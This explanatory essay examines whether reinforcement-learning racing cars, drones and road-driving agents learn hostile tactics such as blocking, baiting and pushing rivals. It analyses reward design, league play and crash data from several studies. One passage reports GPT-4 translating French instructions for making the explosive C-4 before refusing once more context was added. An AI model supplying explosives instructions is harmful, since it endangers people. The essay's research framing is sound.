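Some researchers would rather avoid the word "taunt". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against describing language models with terms such as "believes" and "intends". A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute makes a related point about chess programs. People once explained a program's moves by saying that it liked moving its queen or had trouble understanding the centre. As programs improved, these explanations became less useful than simply noting that a move leads to a win.

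Another objection, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge, is that their behavioural definition may attribute intention to any system that adapts. A thermostat that stops heating a warm room would seem to have intentions under this definition. The behavioural definition is also guaranteed to agree with their definition based on beliefs only if the agent responds optimally to every change, and the CoinRun agent shows that a trained policy can fall far short of this.

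The test can also change more than the experimenter intended. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. They suggest that mentioning C-4 may have made the model recognize what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading would instead be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Moving a rival car onto a bad line presents the same problem, because it also changes the distance between the cars.

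Still, avoiding the word can make a description vague. Ward and colleagues note that researchers often write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something, without making clear what this means. By contrast, the claim that car A slows in order to draw B wide can be tested. If it is true, A should hold its speed when B is already running wide, and if B learns to ignore the lure, A should learn to try another.

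The distinction also affects how engineers fix the problem. Better tyres may be enough if a car makes others brake as a side effect of saving its tyres. But if it gains by making them brake, banning one method may only lead it to another, as Sony AI found with its early blame rules.

The commentary on chess programs is a good argument against attributing moods to machines, but it doesn't rule out attributing aims, since "that move leads to a win" explains the move by its goal. So it seems reasonable to say that a policy intends a reaction once it has passed tests like those above. Saying that it mocks its rival would require evidence of contempt, which none of these tests could provide.

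## Does competitive behaviour learned in simulation appear in physical cars?

Small cars have blocked and shoved each other on a real track, using policies trained entirely in simulation. Most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments with four cars, each a tenth of normal size. Full-size driverless cars also race each other, but a brief search found no documented case of one racing with a policy trained by multi-agent competition. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists only three settings where researchers have demonstrated learned competitive behaviour on physical machines: robot football, small-scale car racing and two-player drone racing.

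### What has to carry over

Suppose a simulated car learns to move across in front of a rival that is trying to pass. The move will work on a real track only if three things stay roughly as they were in training:

- Vehicle control: the car has to reach the gap in time, so its tyres, motor and steering must respond much as the simulated ones did.
- Perception of the rival: a simulator can supply the rival's exact position, but a real sensor may be late or wrong. If a rival is travelling at 3.5 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts it 35 centimetres from where it appears to be.
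- The rival's response: the block succeeds if the rival brakes or goes the long way round. If the rival does neither, the cars collide.

A failure in any of these can make a hostile policy look clumsy or a harmless one look hostile, for example when a car misjudges its rival's position and cuts across it.

### How domain randomisation helps, and what it leaves out

Engineers use domain randomisation mainly to deal with differences in vehicle control and sensing. The simulator draws new values for properties such as tyre grip, steering error and sensor noise, often at the start of each training episode. If ξ stands for the values drawn, training raises the policy's average return over all of them:

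J = E_ξ [ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | ξ ] ]

The policy doesn't receive ξ as an input, so it has to learn actions that work reasonably well for any sampled value. The real car then only needs to fall within the range of simulated cars.

In *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing*, Werner, Seyde and colleagues (2023) varied the top speed of their simulated cars between 3.5 and 4.5 metres per second and shifted the steering by up to 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees). They also added small errors to nearly everything the policy observed. They fitted a model of tyre slip to measurements from a real car and drew a slightly different version of it for each episode, so the simulated tyres varied most where the measurements left tyre slip most uncertain.

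Too much variation can do harm. In *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024) trained policies for two tasks with no variation, low variation, and high variation, which doubled every range. They then compared simulated and physical runs on success rate, total reward and duration. The table shows how far the simulated and physical results differed.

| Variation in training | Two-car race | Four-car intersection |
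|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88% | 9.38% |
| Low | 2.88% | 4.12% |
| High | 8.98% | 33.85% |

Racing cars trained with high variation also won less than a quarter of their races on average. However, each comparison had only 16 simulated and 16 physical runs. One race changes a win rate by more than six percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Randomisation could also affect which hostile tactics a policy learns. Suppose a very close block gains 5 points when it works and loses 10 when it ends in a crash. If the physics never changes and the block works 90 per cent of the time, it gains an average of 3.5 points. If variable grip reduces its success rate to 60 per cent, it loses an average of 1 point. The policy then does better to leave more room, though it might still gain from blocking with a wider margin.

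Contact is particularly hard to simulate. When two cars touch, Werner and colleagues' simulator switches to a lower-fidelity vehicle model and treats the contact as a spring. They don't list the spring's properties among the settings they randomised. Ramming therefore depends on a part of the simulation that is probably less accurate than the rest, whereas blocking can succeed without contact.

Varying the simulated physics does not change how rivals behave, so developers also have to train against different opponents, as Sony AI did with GT Sophy. In *RaceMOP*, Trumpp, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car to overtake rivals that followed a racing line and never reacted to it. A car trained this way can learn to pass, but it cannot learn that a feint or a threat might change what a rival does.

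### Team racing with small cars

Werner and colleagues raced two teams of two cars, and a team's result depended only on its better-placed car. The policy had two layers. The upper layer chose a target position on the track every two seconds, and the lower layer chose steering and speed 20 times a second to reach it.

In simulation, the lower layer first learned basic driving against opponents that steered towards a point further along their path. Both layers then trained against a mix of those opponents and earlier versions of themselves. This took about eight hours on one graphics card, with 2,048 simulated environments running at once. The policies then drove the physical cars without further training.

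The reward gave the cars an incentive to get in each other's way. The largest term in the upper layer's reward, with a weight of 0.4, was for having the team in first place. Another, with a weight of 0.1, was a zero-sum reward for overtaking. The upper layer, which set strategy, had no penalty for collisions, so contact reduced its reward only if the team also lost places. The lower layer had a collision penalty, but with a weight of only 0.005, compared with 1 for reaching the target.

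A motion-capture system tracked all four physical cars, and a base-station computer used its measurements to send them commands, so the cars did not have to find their rivals with their own sensors. The vehicle dynamics and the opponents' reactions were real, but perception was much easier than it would be on a road. Each car also had a protective cover and plastic bars to limit damage from contact.

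The trained team raced 20 times against each of two opposing teams, over five laps at up to 3.5 metres per second. One opposing team used a conventional planner that predicted how the other cars would move and tried to avoid them. The other used policies trained in much the same way, except that each car learned its strategy independently.

| Average over 20 races | Trained team v. planner | Trained team v. independent learners |
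|---|---|---|
| Trained team's wins when it started first | 92% | 100% |
| Trained team's wins when an opponent started first | 63% | 80% |
| Overtakes per team | 2.85 v. 0.95 | 5.00 v. 4.70 |
| Collisions per car | 1.0 v. 0.25 | 1.6 v. 1.8 |

The trained team won 16 of the 20 races against the conventional planner, judging by the percentages, although its cars were slightly slower alone on the track, averaging 6.8 seconds a lap to the planner's 6.7. It must therefore have dealt better with traffic, either by passing well or by getting in the way. The planner was a new kind of opponent for the policy, so the advantage did not depend on meeting familiar rivals.

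Werner and colleagues show three tactics on the physical cars. In one sequence, a car overtakes two opponents. In another, the rear car of a team slows down and blocks both opponents while its teammate pulls away. In the third, a car comes up behind an opponent and performs a "pit manoeuvre", named after a police technique in which one car pushes the back of another sideways. Similar sequences appeared in simulation.

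The blocking is the most convincing case of hostility. A car that slows down gives up its own chance of a good result and benefits only if the cars behind lose time too. Slowing down would achieve nothing if those cars were recordings that could drive straight through the blocker. In a larger field, blocking is usually discouraged because other competitors get much of the benefit. The team reward removes this obstacle because the main beneficiary is a teammate, whose position counts towards the blocker's own reward.

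The pit manoeuvre is harder to interpret from one sequence. It would be hostile if the car gained a place by pushing its opponent aside, but the car might have misjudged its braking. Werner and colleagues report that their policies remained sensitive to nearby cars even when there was little reason to interact with them. On the physical track, this sensitivity, together with control delays and inaccuracies in the simulated dynamics, sometimes made cars swerve too far from the racing line, which could look like an attack.

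The researchers counted overtakes and collisions but not blocks or pit manoeuvres, so it is unclear how often either tactic occurred. The collision figures don't resolve this. Against the planner, the trained team averaged 1.0 collision per car and its opponents 0.25. If every contact between opponents counted once for each car, most of the trained team's collisions must have involved something else, such as a teammate, and teammates did sometimes jostle for position. But the researchers don't explain how they counted collisions, and they may have assigned each one to only one car.

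There is better data on overtaking, although overtaking isn't hostile in itself. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) describes an agent that raced a physical F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale model, against opponents using a range of other algorithms. The agent, which had trained against opponents, had an overtaking rate of 87 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for an agent that had trained only to race. This is good evidence that training with rivals can improve how a car deals with them.

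### Blocking and baiting that stayed in simulation

Samak and colleagues also trained F1TENTH cars to race, and report blocking, baiting and overtaking when they ran the trained policies in simulation. Their physical tests measured wins, reward and duration, so they don't show whether these tactics carried over.

The physical tests also involved only one real car at a time. It drove in an open space while its digital copy raced a virtual rival on a virtual track. The policy chose an action based on what the copy detected, the real car carried out that action, and the copy then moved to match the real car's measured motion. This is a safe and cheap way to test whether a policy can control a physical car. But the track, the rival and its reactions were all simulated, and the real car could not touch its rival.

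An earlier paper by the same researchers describes the tactics in more detail. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Autonomous Vehicles*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2023) present two sequences from simulated races:

- A red car blocks a blue car all the way along a straight. The blue car then takes the corner faster and wider, cuts in front and passes.
- The blue car passes through a gap on the inside of the red car. It then runs wide in the corner, and the red car retakes the lead.

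The researchers call the second sequence "let-pass-and-overtake", and it may be an example of what they later called baiting. But they say the blue car ran wide because it understeered (turned less sharply than its front wheels were pointing), which makes a trap seem unlikely. The red car may simply have benefited from the mistake, and nobody reports testing whether it left the gap to cause it.

It is also doubtful that the leading car was blocking. Each car sensed its surroundings with 27 distance readings over 270 degrees, which left a gap of about 90 degrees at the back. The leading car therefore couldn't detect the blue car directly behind it, and its network received only the current readings, so it couldn't remember where the blue car had been. It could have reacted when the blue car drew partly alongside, or it might have been following its usual line with the blue car stuck behind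 it. Driving the same stretch with no car behind would help settle the question.

The reward offered little direct benefit for blocking. In the 2024 version, a car earned 0.01 for passing a checkpoint, 0.1 for completing a lap, 0.7 for a new best lap, and a small continuous reward for speed. If the cars collided, both lost 1. Samak and colleagues call the race zero-sum, but this reward included nothing for winning or for delaying the other car. A car might still gain by staying in front, because a slower rival could otherwise pass and hold it up.

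Human demonstrations also influenced the driving. For each car, the researchers recorded a person driving it for five laps, and part of the training rewarded the policy for driving similarly. The people deliberately took imperfect lines, and they drove alone, so the cars could not have copied blocking or baiting from them as a response to another car. The cars could still have copied a line that happened to get in a rival's way.

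The demonstrations don't account for everything the cars learned. Policies that only imitated them won less than a quarter of their races on average, while those that also learned from reward with low randomisation won about 35 to 47 per cent. The researchers could test whether imitation contributed to the blocking by training cars without the demonstrations and checking whether they still block in the same places.

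### Crashes without a rival

Physical cars can also become dangerous without any incentive to compete. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to help two groups of cars merge at a roundabout and tested it in a 1:25 scale model city. The policy controlled the lead car in each group, and the cars behind used a standard model of human driving.

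The two leading cars shared one reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The reward encouraged traffic to keep moving and penalized stopping, jerky driving and speeding. As described, it had no explicit penalty for a collision.

To prepare the policy for the physical city, Chalaki and colleagues added errors to its observations, its actions, or both. The errors were random in some versions and chosen by a second agent in others. This "adversary" received the opposite of the driving policy's reward, so it learned to add the errors that lowered the policy's reward the most. It existed only during training and had no car of its own.

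| Errors added in training | Physical trials | Change in average travel time | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.5% shorter | 0 |
| Random, observations only | 18 | 2.6% shorter | 0 |
| Random, actions only | 37 | 2.4% shorter | 0 |
| Random, both | 26 | 9.2% longer | 0 |
| Adversarial, observations only | 26 | 9.6% shorter | 10 |
| Adversarial, actions only | 23 | 6.4% shorter | 0 |
| Adversarial, both | 29 | 6.3% shorter | 0 |

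The baseline was 47 trials in which every car followed the human-driving model, and none ended in a crash. The policy trained with adversarial errors only in its observations saved the most time, but it accelerated especially fast, and its two cars sometimes crashed into each other. It is unclear whether its average travel time includes the trials that ended in crashes.

These cars fail the working test for aggression because neither benefited from the other's loss, though a spectator might well call them aggressive. A policy can learn a dangerous driving style from a training method meant to make it more reliable, and this would need a different remedy from hostility. A better penalty for collisions might help, but there was no reward for beating the other car to remove.

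### Which planners do full-size race cars use?

The small cars raced at up to 3.5 metres per second. Full-size driverless race cars reach about 70 metres per second, which gives each kilogram of car about 400 times as much kinetic energy. A policy that learns by bumping into rivals is therefore much harder to test at full size.

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held its first event in April 2024, when eight teams supplied software for identical 550-horsepower cars. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that won the four-car final. A neural network helped detect other cars, but engineers designed the rules for choosing manoeuvres.

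The planner generated many possible paths for the next four seconds and discarded those that would leave the track, break a speed limit or require too much grip. It scored the rest on six terms, including collision risk and distance from the racing line, and a separate controller followed the best path. The engineers adjusted the weights by hand, so the car could not learn from experience that ramming was advantageous.

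They also programmed the race's rules of priority. The leading car could follow its own line until the car behind tried to overtake. The leading car then had to leave any space that had been available when the attempt began. To determine when a car had to give way, the software checked a cone-shaped area behind it and counted a rival there only if the rival was nearby and far enough to one side.

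This car still caused a collision in a two-car contest before the final. It planned to follow its opponent through a pair of corners, but the opponent braked earlier than the software had predicted. GT Sophy had the same problem with human drivers who braked early. The crash did not benefit the winning team, so a failure of prediction explains it better than hostility does. The engineers then simulated many overtaking situations with different settings before the final to avoid another crash.

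One winning team in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, another competition for full-size driverless race cars, also used a conventional design. According to Trumpp and colleagues, the team used a racing line calculated in advance and a planner that searched a network of possible paths when the car needed to overtake.

Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, come closer to a full-size car with learned tactics. They collected data from a real A2RL car at speeds of up to about 256 kilometres per hour and used it to train a "world model", which predicts how the car and its opponents will move. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning against the predicted opponents. For each decision, the system generates 36 possible paths and uses the world model to score them for safety, physical feasibility and speed.

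As training continued, the system's overtakes rose from 2.78 to 4.80 a lap, while its collision rate fell from 41.9 to 5.8 per cent of encounters. One would expect collisions to rise if it had learned to push its way past, but it could still have learned to make opponents yield without touching them.

These figures and the paper's headline success rate of 88.3 per cent in encounters with opponents all come from simulation. Shan and colleagues report measurements of perception and control from the real car, and they compare the world model's predictions with one real overtaking manoeuvre. The comparison supports the predictions but doesn't establish that the learned policy chose the manoeuvre. Even if the policy did choose it, the policy had practised against predicted opponents, which isn't self-play.

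Evidence about other full-size cars is scarce, especially from the 2025 and 2026 seasons. Racing teams have little reason to publish their tactics while they are still competing, so a team may have raced a policy trained by competition without disclosing it. The published designs show that a car can win without such a policy.

### Virtual attackers and a real car

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues put a full-size automated car on a test track, where it had to respond to surrounding virtual vehicles that they had trained to cause crashes.

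Testers use attackers like these because crashes are rare in ordinary traffic. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 kilometres, a car may have to drive a very long way before testers see how it responds to one. A virtual vehicle can cut in every few minutes, including when the car is least able to respond.

The results need correcting before they can indicate how often the car would crash on a road. If the virtual vehicles cut in 100 times as often as human drivers do, and nothing else differs, each crash that follows a cut-in should count as one hundredth of a crash. Uncorrected results would show which situations the car handles badly but would greatly exaggerate how often they arise.

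Feng and colleagues designed their attackers to be hostile, as Gleave and colleagues did with their adversaries, so the attackers' behaviour is not evidence that ordinary competition makes a driving policy hostile.

The hostility also did not transfer to a physical aggressor. The virtual vehicles had no tyres that could lose grip and no sensors that could mismeasure the car's position, and they could not be damaged. Only the target's response depended on a physical vehicle. Samak and colleagues' races reversed this arrangement, with a learned policy driving a real car against a virtual rival. A test of physical transfer would need real vehicles on both sides, as in Werner and colleagues' races. At full size, the target could be a soft dummy car, so that an attack could succeed without injuring anyone.

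## What do physical drone races show about aggression and safety?

Two sets of physical drone races seem to give conflicting evidence about aggression and safety. The drones that Pasumarti and colleagues trained at the University of Pennsylvania learned to block, and one of them drove its rival into a gate. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ismail Geles and three colleagues from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind report that their drones rarely crashed in races against a human champion, although he crashed out of most of them. The results are easier to reconcile when we compare the rewards and training opponents each team used.

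### Blocks and crashes in Pennsylvania

*Mastering the Art of the Game*, an article from NCSA, the supercomputing centre where the Pennsylvania drones trained, quotes Antonio Loquercio on "defensive blocking to push the opponent towards subpar racelines". This fits the view that the drone in the physical race was blocking, not just running wide. But the paper illustrates only one physical block and doesn't report how many there were, so the drones might have blocked at every contested gate or only occasionally.

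The drones also slowed down after a rival crashed. Their average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and their top speed fell too. Speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 metres per second, so a drone with a rival still flying reached that gate with more than twice the kinetic energy. Once a rival has crashed, the remaining drone is guaranteed the lead but can still lose points for violent turns or a crash. Pasumarti and colleagues say the block happened in a physical race, but they don't specify whether they measured these speeds in physical or simulated flights.

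Unfamiliar opponents caused more trouble than blocking did. On a figure-of-eight track, the team raced its drone three times against each of three others that had trained differently. One of them was the badly transferred drone whose odd flying twice made a leading rival crash. The third race between the two also ended in a draw, after a crash at the start as both rushed towards the central gate. The team's drone had won 66 per cent of 50 simulated races against this opponent on the same track.

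Three races are too few to rank two drones reliably, since one or the other of two equally good drones would win all three a quarter of the time. Pasumarti and colleagues also compared their competitively trained drone with one trained alone to fly quickly from gate to gate. In physical flight, the competitive drone had fewer collisions per lap, and its average speed was closer to its speed in simulation (a difference of 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76). These results don't support the simple view that training for competition makes drones dangerous.

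### Racing a champion in Zurich

The Zurich drones weighed 220 grams and reached 22 metres per second on a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. Their human opponent, five-time Swiss drone-racing champion Marvin Schaepper, flew an identical drone. Each race lasted three laps, and Geles and colleagues measured how much of the race each drone completed before a collision eliminated it.

| Type of race | Number of races | Average completed by the trained drones | Average completed by Schaepper |
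|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 13 by the drones, 10 by Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
| Two trained drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three trained drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four trained drones | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One trained drone v. Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three trained drones v. Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

These averages measure distance completed, not races finished, so Schaepper's 53 per cent over five races means that he finished two at most. The 8.33 per cent that the three drones failed to complete equals one drone missing a whole race or two drones each missing half. In one of those races, two trained drones collided with each other and Schaepper finished second, his best result against three drones.

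A trained drone and Schaepper's drone touched in mid-air once in the five one-on-one races, and never in the four races against three drones. The trained drone must have survived the contact, because it completed all five races. Geles and colleagues don't report who was at fault. One contact in nine races is weak evidence of how often contact would happen in future, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 48 per cent of races. Five finishes are also weak evidence that the trained drone rarely crashes, because a drone that crashed in 45 per cent of its races would still finish five in a row about one time in 20.

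Most of Schaepper's crashes happened when he hit a gate or lost control while trying to catch up. Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure made him take more risks, whereas the drones kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. Schaepper's own account supports the conclusion about him, since he told them that falling behind early forces a pilot to take riskier lines. His best first lap was also faster against one drone (6.06 seconds) than alone (6.63 seconds).

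There is less evidence for the second part, because the drones were seldom behind Schaepper, where they would have had something to gain by forcing a way past. Once moving, he was almost as fast as they were, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds to their 5.10. But from a standing start, their best solo first lap was more than a second faster than his, so he spent most of his racing time chasing.

The trained drones also had much more information about their competitors than Schaepper did. A motion-capture system with 42 cameras tracked every drone up to 400 times a second, and each trained drone received the relative position and velocity of all its competitors, including those behind it. Schaepper flew by watching video from a camera on his drone. This was enough for him to complete all ten solo flights, but a pilot flying in traffic also needs to know what is beside and behind him. Some of the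 gap in completion may therefore come from what he couldn't see rather than how much risk he accepted. Geles and colleagues suggest that camera-based drones would make the comparison fairer.

It's also unclear whether the drones contributed to Schaepper's crashes without touching him. A block like the one in Pennsylvania would have reduced his completion figure without affecting the drone's. Schaepper did find tightly packed drones difficult to anticipate and overtake. The team has published its motion-capture recordings, so other researchers could check how close the nearest drone was each time he hit a gate, and whether it had left its usual line.

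### How league play reduced crashes

The Zurich team trained its drones by league play. In each round, the learning drone had a 75 per cent chance of racing earlier versions of itself, with recent versions appearing more often than old ones. Otherwise, its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four had trained alone and ignored other drones. The other 16 came from different stages in the training of four drones that had learned together, each with its own network. A drone trained this way has to cope with opponents that will not move aside and others that take unfamiliar lines.

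Geles and colleagues then compared training methods in 64,000 simulated races between four drones. The opponents varied from race to race, and the drones' average lap times were close:

| Training method | Average lap | How the drones fared |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Most first places, but failed to finish most races |
| Four drones learning together | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes than drones trained alone, but poor against unfamiliar opponents |
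| Earlier versions of itself only | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the distance |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest completion, and rarely last |

The most striking safety figures come from a separate simulation, in which each policy raced copies of itself in fields of up to eight drones. Averaged over the different field sizes, the crash rate was 23.30 per cent for league play and 77.99 per cent for drones trained alone. The drones trained alone could not observe their rivals, so they flew exactly as they would have on an empty track. Identical copies flew the same lines, and in four-drone races they had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. These crashes are a good reason not to race such a policy against itself, but they aren't evidence of aggression.

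The comparison with drones that learned together is more informative, since those drones could observe their rivals. They avoided their training partners almost perfectly by settling on different lines. When each one raced three copies of itself, it completed only about 60 per cent of the distance, compared with about 90 per cent for drones trained through league play. The drones had learned to avoid particular partners, and the same habits did not work reliably with others.

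The same weakness may explain some of the crashes in Pennsylvania. Pasumarti and colleagues also trained their drones as a pair, using a version of the same learning algorithm and no pool of older or outside opponents, so each drone had little chance to learn what to do when a rival flew badly. League play might have helped, but even the league-trained policy's completion rate fell to 56 per cent with eight drones on the track, twice as many as in training.

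### How much risk is a block worth?

Suppose two Pennsylvania drones approach the last gate of a lap almost level. The drone that gets through in the lead earns 10 points for the gate and 50 for the lap, while the other earns 5 for the gate. A drone that crashes earns nothing and loses 2.

If a drone flies its normal line, it has an even chance of leading and can expect:

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5 points

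Now suppose that a block raises its chance of leading to 80 per cent, provided that it doesn't crash. If *p* is the probability that the block makes it crash, it can expect:

(1 − *p*) × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5) − 2*p* = 49 − 51*p* points

The block is worth trying if 49 − 51*p* is more than 32.5, so *p* must be below about 32 per cent. A drone could crash in almost a third of its blocks and still score more on average than it would without blocking. Raising the penalty for a crash from 2 points to 50 changes the expected score to 49 − 99*p* and lowers the limit to about 17 per cent. The acceptable risk only halves, although the penalty is 25 times as large, because most of the loss under the 2-point penalty came from missing the chance to win 60 points, and that part stays the same.

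This calculation assumes that the normal line carries no risk of a crash, that the 50 and 80 per cent chances are correct, and that nothing after the gate matters. It also ignores discounting and the small penalties for turning hard and for contact. The result is similar at the start of a lap, even though a drone that crashes there also loses the later gates. If a block at the first gate decides who leads throughout, the leader earns 110 points and the follower 30, and blocking is worthwhile at a crash risk of up to 25 per cent.

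The Zurich drones had much less reason to take such a risk. They earned 1 point for each metre of progress towards the next gate, or 14 points per second at a typical speed of 14 metres per second. They also earned points for their position in the race at each step, 50 times a second. In a two-drone race, the leader earned 0.01 points per step and the follower 0.005, so taking the lead added only a quarter of a point per second.

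With the discount factor that Geles and colleagues used (0.985 per step), a drone in the middle of a race will earn about 19 more points on average if it keeps flying. Leading throughout adds a third of a point. A block that raises the chance of leading from 50 to 80 per cent gains the drone about 0.1 points, while a crash loses it about 20, including a penalty of just over 1 point. Blocking raises the drone's expected score only if the risk of crashing is below about half a per cent.

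| Situation | Highest crash risk at which the block is worth trying |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, final gate of a lap | 32% |
| The same, with a crash penalty of 50 | 17% |
| Pennsylvania, first gate of a lap | 25% |
| Zurich, middle of a race | 0.5% |

The last figure is rougher than the others because it assumes that speed is constant and the lead never changes again, but it is so much lower that small corrections would hardly matter. The figure also helps to explain why the Zurich drones did not fly faster against a rival. Their fastest race against Schaepper took 16.28 seconds, and their fastest solo race took 16.07. They earned points for every metre with or without a rival, whereas the Pennsylvania drones earned most of their points by staying ahead.

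Drones with a low tolerance for crashing still have an incentive to block, because a block that carries no risk is worth a tenth of a point. Geles and colleagues list blocking among the behaviours their drones learned, although the physical manoeuvre they analyse in detail is an overtake. The two experiments therefore differ more in how much danger the drones will accept when blocking than in whether competition teaches them to block.

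The reward doesn't explain every difference in the results. The two teams also used different drones and tracks, and only the Zurich policy had a memory of recent events. The clearest way to separate the effects of reward and opponents would be to train drones with the Pennsylvania reward in a league and others with the Zurich reward in a single pair, then race them all on the same track.

### The penalty for flying too close

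The Zurich reward also included a penalty for getting within 20 centimetres of another drone. As printed in the version of the paper dated 19 June 2026, the penalty at each step is:

(λ₄ × speed + 1) × exp(−λ₅ × *d*)

Here *d* falls from 1 when the drones are 20 centimetres apart to 0 at 10 centimetres, which counts as a collision. The team set λ₄ to 0.01 and λ₅ to 7, so the penalty rises steeply over the last few centimetres. At 14 metres per second, it is about 0.001 points at 20 centimetres, 0.03 at 15 and 1.14 at 10. At that speed, a drone earns 0.28 points per step for progress, so the penalty exceeds this reward when the gap is less than about 12 centimetres. Like GT Sophy's penalty for any collision, it applies whichever drone is at fault.

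Geles and colleagues trained drones with four values of λ₄ from 0 to 1. For each value, they raced four league-trained policies against copies of themselves. Drones with a lower λ₄ flew faster but crashed earlier, though lap times differed by only a few hundredths of a second. With the chosen value of 0.01, drones completed more than 89 per cent of the distance.

It isn't clear what this experiment changed, because the text and the formula are inconsistent. In the text, λ₄ scales the penalty for approaching an opponent, so setting it to zero would remove the whole penalty. In the formula, λ₄ scales only the part that depends on speed, so setting it to zero would only reduce the penalty at 10 centimetres from 1.14 to 1. The June version still contains both descriptions. λ₄ also affects the penalty for colliding with another drone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a distance.

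On either reading, some of the drones' safety came from penalties for danger. This qualifies the team's suggestion that self-play can teach safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". The designers used the reward to discourage flying close, although a penalty isn't strictly a constraint, because a drone can still fly close if the gain is large enough.

The penalty might not have prevented the Pennsylvania block. A drone can swing wide and force a rival towards a gate frame while staying 30 centimetres away, and neither team's reward penalizes it if the rival crashes. The Zurich drones had a strong incentive to avoid their own crashes, but this protects a rival mainly when both drones would crash together.

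### From drones to cars

The same trade-off between risk and reward applies to any vehicle that learns from reward, and the small cars in Werner and colleagues' team races also blocked when their reward depended heavily on position. The difficulty with unfamiliar opponents probably carries over too, since a car on a public road encounters unfamiliar road users all the time. Geles and colleagues propose adding models of human behaviour to the training league. For road use, the league would need to include drivers who hesitate, fail to look or brake for no obvious reason, as well as fast racers.

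The way the drones got information about their surroundings carries over less well to road driving. Both teams relied on motion capture in an indoor arena, although the Zurich team added errors to the measurements during training and sometimes hid opponents from the learning drone. A car on a road has to detect other vehicles with its own sensors, and a lorry can hide a cyclist from them.

Drone races also have no traffic rules. When two drones reach a gate together, neither has priority, so it is hard to decide whether a drone that takes a wide line has taken space the other was entitled to. On a road, a driver who moves across to stop another from merging may be breaking a rule. Cars also have less room to avoid a blocker. A drone can sometimes pass above or below, while a car may have only the next lane or the verge.

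The largest difference is how much harm a crash can do. At top speed, a Zurich drone has about 53 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 2,700 times as much, and it carries people. A reward for driving therefore has to penalize harm to others, which the Pennsylvania reward did not do. In the final-gate example, a block that is safe for the blocker gains 16.5 points. With a 50-point penalty for making the rival crash, blocking would stop being worthwhile once a third of blocks caused a crash. If only one block in 100 caused a crash, the penalty would have to be more than 1,650 points to deter blocking. Penalties that large can make a vehicle too timid to move among others, as Sony AI found with GT Sophy.

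## Do road-driving policies trained by self-play drive aggressively?

Most simulated cars trained by self-play merge, queue and give way to each other, because each car is rewarded for reaching its own destination, not for arriving before the others. Some do drive aggressively, mainly because developers want a mixture of drivers in the training traffic and lower the collision penalty for a few of them. Even the careful ones have trouble with traffic rules that their rewards didn't cover, and with drivers who behave differently from the ones they trained with.

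### Rewarding cars for arriving

A racing drone can get more reward when its rival falls behind. But a car rewarded for reaching a destination gets the same reward whether the car next to it arrives early, arrives late or crashes, so slowing that car down for its own sake would only waste time.

Conflict remains wherever two cars need the same piece of road at the same time. This is the hawk-dove game again, with a few seconds saved as the prize and the collision penalty as the injury, so the size of that penalty strongly influences how aggressively the cars learn to drive.

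Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this kind of reward to train simulated road users for a total of 1.6 billion kilometres in Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple. The training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

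Gigaflow places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps and gives each a random destination. A single neural network controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The network learns entirely from reward, with no recordings of human driving.

In one of the researchers' tests, an obstruction forced several lanes of a motorway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars from the furthest lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion every car got through without an incident. These cars had nothing to gain from keeping others out, whereas a racing car in front would have.

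### One network, many driving styles

Gigaflow's reward combines payments for reaching goals with penalties for such things as collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and running red lights. The simulator gives each road user its own random weights for these terms at the start of an episode. The policy receives its own weights as inputs, which is called reward conditioning. If *C* stands for the weights, training raises the average return over all of them:

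J = E_C [ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | C ] ]

This resembles the formula for domain randomisation, except that the policy here receives the randomised values as inputs. It can therefore learn to drive cautiously when the penalty for collisions is high and boldly when it is low. After training, a developer can change the driving style by changing these inputs, without retraining the network.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues vary the collision weight to produce drivers "from very aggressive to very conservative". Some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver can observe the position, speed and size of nearby vehicles, but not their reward weights or destinations. A car approaching a green light can't tell whether the van on the side road will stop, so it has to learn to handle both possibilities. The aggressive drivers are included for variety, much as the Zurich drones'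 training league included opponents that would not move aside.

The researchers also gave agents a small penalty for every step they take to reach their goals, except while they are stationary. This makes the agents more willing to wait at lights and junctions.

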